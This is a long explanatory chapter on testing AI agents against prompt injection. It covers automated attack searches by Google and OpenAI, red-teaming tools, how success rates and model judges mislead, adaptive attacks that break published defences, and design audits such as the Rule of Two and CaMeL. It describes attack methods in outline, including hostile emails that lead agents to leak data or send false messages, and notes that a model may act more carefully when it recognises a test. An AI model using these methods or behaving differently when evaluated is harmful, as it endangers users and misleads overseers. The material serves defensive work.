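Google DeepMind described its system in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The imagined attacker wants to steal private information through an email. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains the test. The researchers give an invented conversation to an AI agent that can read and send email. In the conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The conversation ends with the user asking for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if it only summarises the email.

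The attacker controls the email but doesn't know what the user has said to the agent. An email that works in only one conversation is therefore of little use. The attacker's goal can be written like this:

`t* = argmax_t E_h [ P( send(s_h, a) | h, t ) ]`

Here `t` is the text of the hostile email, `h` is the conversation, `s_h` is the private information in that conversation, and `a` is the attacker's address. `P` is the probability that the agent sends `s_h` to `a`, given `h` and `t`. `E_h` averages this probability over the possible conversations, and `argmax_t` selects the text with the highest average, `t*`.

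If one email works 90% of the time in half of the conversations and 10% of the time in the rest, it works 50% of the time on average. An email that works 60% of the time in every conversation is better for the attacker, even though it never reaches 90%.

Software can check the result because the researchers know the private information and the attacker's address in advance. It only has to look at what the agent sent and where, without interpreting the summary that the user reads, which might be accurate even if the attack succeeded.

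The researchers generated 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario and used a test set of 500 examples. A varied test set shows whether an email works generally or only on the conversations used to write it. The framework measures only information theft, so it wouldn't reveal whether the same email could make the agent delete a file or give the user a wrong delivery date.

### How the searches improve an email

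The framework has four search methods, three of which Google explains in its blog post. In Actor Critic, an attacking model suggests an email, and the system under attack returns a probability that the email would succeed. The attacking model uses that probability to revise the email and repeats this until an email works.

Beam Search starts with an email that asks for the private information. If the agent refuses, the software adds random tokens to the end of the email and measures the probability of success again. It keeps the tokens only if the probability has risen. The finished email may end in gibberish, which a person would notice but an agent might not treat as suspicious.

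The third method is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, which other researchers had developed for jailbreaks. An attacking model writes several versions of an email, drops the unpromising ones and writes new versions of the rest. Google's adaptation uses only the text that the system under attack produces, not its probabilities.

A stranger who emails a Gemini user would not normally see the model's probabilities either. A high success rate for Actor Critic or Beam Search therefore shows that a weakness exists, but a high rate for TAP is better evidence that an outsider could find it. The distinction matters less for a product built on a model with public weights, because an attacker can run a copy and read its probabilities.

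### Results for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5

The researchers first attacked Gemini 2.0 with no added defences. In every setting, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, which would mean more than 350 thefts in 500 examples.

They then tried defences, including several that other researchers had proposed:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| In-context learning | The prompt includes examples of attacks and of the right response to them |
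| Spotlighting | The application marks the untrusted text |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords the incoming text, so an attack that depends on exact wording may stop working |
| Classifier | A separate model looks for malicious instructions |
| Self-reflection | The model checks whether something has gone wrong |
| Perplexity filter | The application rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, such as random tokens |

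The baseline defences considerably reduced the success rate of fixed attacks. The researchers then used adaptive attacks, running the search with the defence switched on. Each email's score now reflected how well it got past that defence, so the search moved towards wording that the defence handled badly. Spotlighting and self-reflection were much less effective against these attacks.

Google DeepMind concludes that a defence tested only on fixed attacks gives a false sense of security. This is a more serious problem than an ordinary gap in test coverage, because an attacker who meets a defence has a reason to look for exactly the cases it misses. (The next section covers the wider research on adaptive attacks.)

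Google used the automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The system generated injections aimed at sensitive information, and the researchers trained the model to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. The attack success rate was about 47 percentage points lower than with Gemini 2.0. If the rate fell from 80% to 33%, for example, the attack would still work one time in three.

The training probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison can't show how much because Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Google DeepMind says the training had no significant effect on the model's ordinary work. It also says no model is completely immune, and it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

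### What Google reports for its 2026 model

Those results are from May 2025, and Google has since released several newer models. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google calls Argon its most resilient model yet against indirect injection. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests.

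The 0.7% result doesn't show that Gemini has become a hundred times safer since the 70% result for Gemini 2.0, because 70% was a minimum for the best attack in each setting, whereas 0.7% could be an average that includes many weak attacks. Punto Informatico doesn't report which attacks Google used or whether those attacks adapted to the model.

The summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review on a blog that follows AI releases, the summary says that Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" and did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all the tests. The reviewer considers Argon's resistance to injection world class, but complains that many of the report's scores are hard to interpret and that Google switches between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always comes out ahead.

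The review raises another problem for automated testing, which is that Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it is being evaluated. Thezvi finds the evidence mixed on how far this affects the results. An invented conversation with a made-up passport number may look like a test, and if the model is more careful when it recognises one, attacks will succeed less often in the audit than against real users. An auditor could reduce this risk by using realistic mail and comparing the results with those from the obviously artificial conversations.

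A test of the model alone also leaves out the defences around it, which may stop an attack that succeeds against the model. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes filters, link rules and confirmation requests like those in Workspace, and a separate agent that reviews proposed actions while Gemini works.

It makes sense to attack both the model alone and the whole product. The first test shows how much the other layers have to stop, and the second shows what gets through. Attacks on the whole product are harder to automate because the testing software has to create accounts, deliver emails and restore everything to its original state between attempts.

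### OpenAI's trained attacker

Google's searches improve one email at a time, whereas OpenAI trained the attacking model itself to become better at writing attacks in general. The target was the agent in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. This agent can read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf.

The attacking model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and so makes it more likely to do similar things later. Before it commits to an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had encountered that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, often several times.

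Suppose the draft attack tells the agent to forward a tax document, and the agent opens the document but stops before sending it. A pass-or-fail score would count this the same as an attack the agent never noticed. The full record shows where the attack failed, so the attacking model can work on that step.

OpenAI gives three reasons for using reinforcement learning to train its automated attacker. Reinforcement learning can cope with harmful tasks that take many steps, such as making a bank transfer, where the attacker learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. The attacker is also built on OpenAI's most advanced models, so it should become more capable as they do. Finally, the company can use more computing power to search for attacks, and the process resembles how a persistent human attacker learns from failures.

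OpenAI says the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks produced a particular phrase or a single unwanted tool call. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

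A mail assistant's auditors would want to find this kind of attack, but one demonstration doesn't show how often it works. OpenAI gives no success rates for the attacker before or after the repair. Its claim to have found new strategies is believable, since it had access to information that outsiders lack, but outsiders can't tell how many strategies there were or how much they differed.

OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The records of successful attacks also revealed weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or the safety instructions in the model's context. When OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can have the automated attacker imitate that technique and look for related ones.

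An attacker model trained this way could still have blind spots. Rewarding it only for success does little to encourage it to search for other methods once one works reliably. The agent then learns to resist that method, and a retest with the same attacker may show a large improvement while other methods still work. Human testers found such gaps after OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training, which also used attacks written by a model. An auditor should therefore retest with people or with an attacker that was not used in the training.

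The simulator can also give wrong results. If it leaves out an approval screen, an attack may succeed there but fail in the real browser. If it leaves out a tool, the search will never find attacks that use that tool. Auditors have to replay each attack the search finds in the real product before including it in the audit report.

OpenAI doesn't expect this process to end. It says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, although OpenAI is more hopeful about how far continual testing can reduce the risk.

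### PyRIT, garak and promptfoo

Most companies can't train their own attacker, but several tools for automated attacks are free. One is Microsoft's PyRIT. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) say that the tool began as a set of separate scripts used by the company's AI Red Team, and that the team has used it in more than 100 operations. That exceeds the total in Microsoft's own history, so they may have meant products rather than operations.

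A tester assembles an attack in PyRIT from six kinds of component. For the mail assistant, the tester could start with a dataset of hostile instructions. A converter would change each one, perhaps by translating it, rewording it or encoding it in base64. The target, which receives the text, is usually a model, but it can also be an inbox or a website that a model may read, which makes PyRIT suitable for indirect injection. A scorer judges the response, and the memory stores the exchange. The orchestrator runs these parts in order.

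An orchestrator can send one message and stop, or it can have a second model hold a conversation and adapt to each answer. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the second method on Gandalf, a game by the security firm Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The game's ten levels have increasingly strong defences. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

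This shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence about real products. The four levels were the easiest, and the attacker could adjust after each failed attempt while Gandalf had no memory of earlier messages. A product that detects repeated attempts would be harder to attack.

PyRIT's memory stores the original and converted versions of each instruction, and does the same for responses that need decoding. Without the original, a tester who found a successful attack in base64 or in a language they couldn't read might not know what the model had been asked to do. The stored exchanges also let a second tester check the scorer's decision later.

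NVIDIA's garak works more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. It sends prompts from a library of probes, each aimed at a known type of weakness, and detectors examine the responses. In 2024, Lopez Munoz and colleagues wrote that their tool, PyRIT, supports a wider range of attacks than its rival garak, including long conversations, images and languages other than English. Garak may have gained some of those features since. Garak's ready-made library is still an advantage for a company that wants a quick first check of a model.

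Promptfoo is aimed more at the developers of a particular application. They describe the application and its purpose in a configuration file, and the tool can generate attacks for that application. They can also write their own test cases and run them whenever they change the prompt or the model.

| Tool | What it sends | How it judges the result | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
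| PyRIT | Stored prompts, altered versions of them, or messages that an attacking model writes during a conversation | Rules, a classifier or a language model | The whole exchange, before and after conversion | Harm that the tester didn't tell the scorer to look for |
| garak | Prompts from a library of known weaknesses | Detectors, which may be simple rules or models | Prompts, responses and the detectors' results | Flaws in one product's own tools and data |
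| promptfoo | The developers' test cases, or attacks generated for their application | Rules or a language model | Inputs, responses and results, for comparison between versions | Harm that the application's description leaves out |
| A fuzzer | Huge numbers of malformed inputs | It watches for a crash | The input that caused the crash | Flaws that don't cause a crash |

The three AI tools overlap, and a company could use garak on a new model, promptfoo after each change and PyRIT for a detailed attack. If the company checks only the model's responses, all three would miss problems such as the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent or a false memory that does nothing until a later session. An auditor can also use tools that map the agent's code and data, which a later section covers, to find a dangerous route from a stranger's email to the sending tool.

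### When a model judges the attack

A fuzzer can usually detect that something has gone wrong because the operating system reports the crash. Some crashes are harmless, and some serious flaws cause none. If the webmail shows Anna a colleague's messages, for example, the program keeps running normally. But a crash needs no interpretation, so a fuzzer can check millions of inputs with little effort.

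For an AI product, whether an action is right can depend on who asked for it. An assistant should send a contract to an outside address if the user requested it, for example. A short program can search the record of tool calls for a clearly forbidden action, as in Google's email test. But a person or another model has to judge harm that lies in the meaning of an answer, such as a summary that recommends the wrong supplier.

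Simple rules often fail on text. A rule that searches for the attacker's phrase would count a response as a successful attack even if the assistant quoted the phrase to warn Anna about it. A rule that searches for a passport number might miss one written with spaces or spelled out in words.

A judging model handles such variations better but makes other mistakes. In one of the Gandalf conversations, the scorer marked the attack as successful because the response contained a word, spelled out with spaces, that was clearly presented as the secret. It might have done the same if the chatbot had made the word up. The reliable test is to enter the word in the game and see whether it opens the next level. For the mail assistant, the equivalent is to check whether the attacker's inbox received the contract.

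A judge that reads only the final answer can also miss what the tools did. The text under review may contain the attacker's instructions, so a judging model is itself open to prompt injection. Testers can limit this risk by giving the judge only the evidence it needs and by using ordinary code to check any action that leaves a record.

A judge's errors matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose an automated attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them work. The judge recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It reports 90 real successes and 198 false ones, so the measured success rate is about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the attacks reported to the developers didn't work.

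If a repair cut the real rate from 70% to 1%, the same judge would report about 64% before the repair and 2.9% afterwards. The real rate would fall 70-fold, but the reported rate would fall only about 22-fold. A judge that misses many successes and rarely raises false alarms would instead make the remaining risk look smaller than it is.

An automated search makes these errors worse if it uses the judge's score to choose its next attempt. It then selects for responses that the judge wrongly scores as successes, just as it selects for emails that a defence wrongly classifies as harmless. After thousands of rounds, the highest-scoring attacks may be ones that the judge counted as successes even though the product did nothing wrong.

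The testers should therefore have people review a random sample of the judge's decisions. The sample has to include attempts that the judge marked as failures, because reviewing only the reported successes will never reveal the successes that the judge missed. The testers should also keep the judge's model and instructions the same when comparing two versions of a product. Otherwise, a lower success rate may mean only that the judge has become stricter about what counts as a success.

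## What an attack success rate proves

One successful attack proves that the webmail's search box is faulty, and repeating the attack after the repair shows whether the repair worked. A test of the mail assistant usually produces a success rate instead, such as 3 successes in 500 attempts. Even if the judge scored every attempt correctly, that rate applies only to that test, and a company that treats it as the chance of a real theft can be badly wrong.

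### What goes into the rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in a defined test. It means little unless the audit report also states who attacked, how many tries they had, which tools the agent could use, which safeguards were on and what counted as success.

Suppose auditors send the mail assistant 50 hostile emails, 20 times each, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1%. If ten different emails worked once each, then 20% of the emails worked at least once. If a single email produced all ten successes, then only 2% of the emails worked, but that one worked half the time. The developers need to know about that email, and they can't identify it from the 1% rate alone.

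The same model can also look safe or unsafe depending on the environment it works in. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards can change the result just as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent built on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them.

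A more useful finding for the mail assistant might read, "An automated attacker with access to the assistant's replies made 500 attempts, with the sending tool and all filters switched on, and the contract reached the attacker's address twice."

### AgentDojo

Researchers often measure the attack success rate on a shared set of tests, such as the widely used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. The attacker's text is in an email, file or web page that the agent is likely to read during the task. A short program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money moved. *AgentDojo* uses a program for this check because an injection might fool a model acting as judge.

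AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack and the share it completes correctly under attack. These two measures show when the attack success rate is low only because the agent does nothing or is incompetent. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

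The original version of AgentDojo has 629 security cases, many of which share an attacker goal. The office suite, for instance, pairs each of 40 tasks with each of six goals to make 240 cases. If a model never emails a security code to a stranger, attacks with that goal fail in all 40 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was that sensitive, so the average success rate depends heavily on which goals the designers chose.

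AgentDojo's designers also warned that a static benchmark would be of limited use, and they let other researchers add attacks. The benchmark has grown since, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. But several developers tested their defences only against the few stock attacks that came with it.

### What a clean result rules out

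Suppose the auditors make 500 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is `p` and the attempts are independent, the chance of this clean result is `(1 − p)^500`. With a true rate of 1%, that chance is 0.7%, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is lower. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 61%, so the auditors would probably get a clean result even though the flaw is still there.

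The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

`1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%`

Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same answer. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 clean attempts. To confirm a fix for an attack email that used to work one time in twenty, they would need 59 clean retests.

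Low success rates add up when attackers can keep trying. An attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt has a 63% chance (`1 − 0.99^100`) of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a mail service receives a million malicious emails and 0.1% of them work, 1,000 attacks succeed.

These bounds help in judging dramatic claims. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and recorded no successful attacks, a result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called "a big deal". The result is a large improvement, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent might meet, the same kind of attack could work in up to 2.3% of those situations and the test could have missed it.

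### When attempts are not independent

The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Published figures often don't fit these assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

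The most likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios that are not equally vulnerable. Suppose an attack never works in 90 of 100 scenarios and works 10% of the time in the other ten. The average is 1%, and the formula predicts that the attack will succeed in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts. But it can succeed only in those ten, and it will in nearly all of them. The formula overstates how many scenarios are at risk and greatly understates the risk to those ten.

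Other effects raise the real figure. An attacker who reads the assistant's replies can improve each attempt, so the fiftieth may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Successes can also come in clusters. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 employees, the same filter and model process every copy, and wording that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again, so the company might see no thefts for months and then hundreds in a day.

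The remaining problem is that auditors choose the attacks, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. A pollster can generalise from 500 voters picked at random from the electorate, but auditors can't pick at random from the emails that criminals will write next year. The estimate of 1,000 successes in a million emails assumes that criminals will send the same mixture of good and bad attacks as the testers did, but a criminal who finds one email that works will send that one instead of the mixture.

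### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how far a fixed test can mislead. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and attacked each one with methods that adapted to it. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They worked by changing the prompt, retraining the model, adding a filter, or using a check that was meant to be secret.

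For most of the injection defences, they used 80 AgentDojo cases. An automated search proposed an attack, observed what happened and revised it, up to 800 times per case. They also checked successful attacks by hand, to make sure the search hadn't merely fooled the scoring. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Defence | How it works | Stock attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
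|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a trained classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard was the most effective defence, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Results also depended on the model. GPT-5 Mini resisted the stock attack every time without any defence, but the search still succeeded in 75% of cases.

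The stock column gives the share of cases in which one standard message worked, while the search column gives the share in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, so some of the increase comes from the extra attempts. The higher rate still counts against the defences, because real attackers can also try more than once, and the search typically needed only 14 attempts against Gemini with Spotlighting.

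Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the search, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

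In the contest, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when a filter called PromptGuard protected it, compared with 9.3% when there was no filter. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers, so the difference probably arose because different people entered the two challenges or put in different amounts of effort. A success rate from a contest therefore depends on the entrants as well as the product.

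The study used models from 2025 and gave some attacks information that an outsider would not have, such as a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues focused on whether the defences could be broken, and less on the resources this would take. They also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The next section covers such designs. These limits don't undermine their conclusion that the best result an evaluation can give is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

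### Developers' figures from 2026

The newest models do much better than those, at least in the tests that their developers publish:

| Test | Results | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's attacks, as Anthropic used them in July | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Meta's Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | At least one success within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan's attacks, as OpenAI used them in September | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | At least one success within 15 attempts |
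| OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | Average share of attempts |
| Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon | 0.7% | Share of cases, with the attacks unspecified |

The first row comes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The next two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives the internal results as the share of attacks resisted. Punto Informatico reported the Gemini figure.

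Figures are comparable only within a row. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied the attacks for both of the first two rows, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. The attack sets differed. TechFeed describes Anthropic's as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while OpenAI's had 1,810 attacks. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third of Sol's, which suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra. Only a test of both models on the same set, with equivalent safeguards, could confirm that.

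The attack success rate in OpenAI's internal tests fell 18-fold from Sol to Astra, but the rate on Gray Swan's attacks fell only about threefold. This may be because OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its models and to test them internally. The outside test is better evidence, though its attacks came from contests held no later than April, so nobody had revised them against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the internal percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

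Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved.

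A fixed test also stops being useful once models nearly always pass it. For this reason, OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests and Anthropic has replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A customer who compares this year's rate with last year's may be comparing results from two different tests.

Independent researchers can run the same test on models from different suppliers. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six suppliers through the same AgentDojo tasks to see whether security comparisons hold when conditions change. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to present an adaptive method that isolates individual variables. This method can separate the model's effect from that of its tools and safeguards, which comparing two system cards cannot do.

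### Lower rates or no successes

Some people see the falling rates as real progress. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that with layered defences the success rate against Opus 5 "drops to ~0". Even a rate above zero can make an attack not worth the effort. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed at a rate of 5% and 500 at 0.2%, and each attempt might trigger an alert.

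Conventional security also sometimes allows a small chance that an attack will succeed. A thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in three tries, and banks accept that risk because the card stops working after the third wrong guess.

On the stricter view, any attack an outsider can repeat is a failure. Nobody would call the webmail's search box secure if SQL injection worked on only 1% of attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* likewise describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

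The disagreement depends largely on whether the defender can limit the attempts. A bank can, because it counts every guess at a PIN. But an attacker who wants to rob users of a public mail assistant can open an account, test emails privately until one works reliably, and send it once, so the victim's company never sees the failures. The attacker may not need to know much about the victim either, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that such knowledge helped attacks only marginally.

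The relevant success rate is then that of the finished email, which can be far above the average for all the drafts. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes one crafted attack that saved false information to Claude's memory in 5 of 10 runs. In every run, the model had detected a possible injection or questioned whether it should save the information. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but even 19% would be enough for a thief.

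A falling attack success rate on the same test is good evidence that a model has improved, and the improvement protects users from careless or opportunistic attackers. But a falling rate is weak grounds for letting the mail assistant send contracts without approval. An auditor who has found an attack email that works should keep the finding open however rarely it succeeds, and use the success rate to decide how urgently the developers need to act.

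## Auditing the design: which untrusted data can reach which powers

Even if attacks rarely succeed, somebody may eventually write an email that fools the mail assistant. An auditor can assume this will happen and ask what the assistant could do next. That depends on the connected tools and the code around them, so the auditor can work out most of it from the design without sending any hostile emails.

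David C describes the worst case as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. If a stranger with direct access to the sending tool could steal a contract, a stranger whose email the assistant reads might be able to as well.

With this approach, the auditor doesn't need to guess which attacks criminals will write. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the text is hidden from the user and whether it waits for a condition before taking effect. It found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of the nine benchmarks it examined. An attack of an untested kind still needs a route from the attacker's text to a tool, and the auditor can look for that route.

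### A path audit of the mail assistant

The auditor first lists everything that can enter the token sequence and asks who could have written it. The developers wrote the system prompt and Anna typed the request, so the auditor trusts both. Anyone could have written an email that comes from outside the company. Internal email normally comes from colleagues, but someone who has stolen a colleague's password could also send it. Suppliers can upload files to the shared folder, and a tool's publisher can change its description in an update. The auditor should trust a saved note no more than the least trusted text in the session that produced it.

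The auditor then ranks the tools by the worst thing each could do and whether anyone could undo it. Sending a message outside the company ranks highest, because nobody can recall a leaked contract. Sending a message to a colleague is next, because a fraudulent payment request from Anna's address would be persuasive. Saving a note does no harm until a later session. The inbox and file searches change nothing, but they bring private material into the token sequence, and another tool can then send it out. The answer on Anna's screen also belongs on the list, because EchoLeak leaked data through an image in an answer.

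Next, the auditor draws a line from every source to every tool, because any text in the token sequence can affect any later tool call. The auditor removes a line only where ordinary code blocks it. An attacker could write to five of the seven sources, and there are six tools, which makes 30 lines from untrusted sources. Some attacks combine two lines, as when an email leads the model to create a note in March and the note leads it to redirect a contract in April.

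The company can then cut a path, limit it or require human approval. These are some reasonable choices:

| Path | Possible harm | Decision | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email to a message outside the company | The attacker receives a contract | Approval: Anna confirms every attachment, and every address she didn't type | Some speed |
| Outside email to a message to a colleague | A colleague acts on a fraudulent request | Limit: the application sends plain text and labels it as the assistant's | Links and attachments |
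| Outside email to a saved note | A false note affects later sessions | Cut: the application saves no notes after a session takes in outside text | Useful facts from suppliers |
| Outside email to an image in the answer | The image's address carries data out | Cut: the application loads no outside images | Pictures in summaries |
| Shared folder to the answer | Anna pays into a false account | Limit: the application shows which file the number came from and who last edited it | Little, but Anna has to check |

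Existing login checks don't answer these questions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the mail server can't check whether Anna wanted the assistant to send the message.

The auditor can test each block without having to fool the model. The auditor replaces the model with a short script that outputs the forbidden tool call, such as one that sends a contract to a stranger, and checks that the application blocks it. The result doesn't vary between runs, so the company can retest the block the same way it would retest the webmail's search box.

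### Three design rules

Developers also need a quick check to use when they connect a new tool. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell such an agent to fetch the private data and send it out. The mail assistant has all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server provided them in a single tool, because it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes.

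Willison is mainly concerned about users who combine tools from different publishers. A firm can close a leak in its own product, but it cannot control which tools a user combines.

Willison's rule covers only data theft. Suppose the company removes the sending tool, blocks outside images and adds a tool that deletes files. The assistant then satisfies the rule because it can no longer communicate with outsiders, but a hostile email could still make it delete everything in Anna's folders.

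Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) handles this case better. It says that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. Deleting a file changes something, so the assistant still has all three. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

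Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot similar to Anna's assistant. The developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Anna deals with suppliers and needs the assistant to work with her real mail, so only the last option suits her.

The rule is weaker when an agent has just two of the properties. In a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm even without private data. For example, if an agent with no access to private data reads customers' complaints and updates the company's public website, a hostile complaint could make it announce a false product recall. Meta says the rule protects against the most severe consequences of injection, but that satisfying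 it isn't enough to protect against other threats.

Meta's rule can also miss attacks stored in memory, because it applies to one session at a time. Anna's April session contains no outside email, so the assistant appears to have only two properties, but it still retrieves the note that an email planted in March. Chang and colleagues describe the same gap in defences that label text by source. A developer who uses the rule should count memory as untrustworthy unless the application tracks where each entry came from.

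The privilege-drop rule that David C cites lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. It would prevent both the deletion and the false recall, because a stranger has permission to do neither. The rule is weaker against text from people who have a lot of access. If a thief uses the finance director's account to email Anna, the assistant treats the email as the director's. Read literally, the rule could even give the assistant more access than Anna has, so a sensible version allows only what both Anna and the director may do. The application can also get the author wrong, such as when a colleague pastes a supplier's paragraph into an internal document. Chang and colleagues say that insider threats and mislabelled sources still require a classifier to judge the text.

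Meta's rule is probably the best first check for a product like the mail assistant, because it covers damage as well as theft and allows human approval. But it only separates products that need supervision from those that don't. The company still needs the list of paths to decide what Anna should approve.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

All three rules assume that one model reads everything and chooses the actions. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison and divides the work between two models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain how CaMeL works and test it on groups of agents.

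Suppose Anna asks the assistant to find out when a supplier will deliver and tell the warehouse. The planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
emails = search_inbox("supplier delivery")
date = reader("When will the delivery arrive?", emails)
send_message("warehouse", "Delivery is due on " + date)
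```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the emails under the name `emails`, and the planning model never sees them. On the second line, the interpreter passes the emails to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before it runs a tool, it checks those records against the company's security policies.

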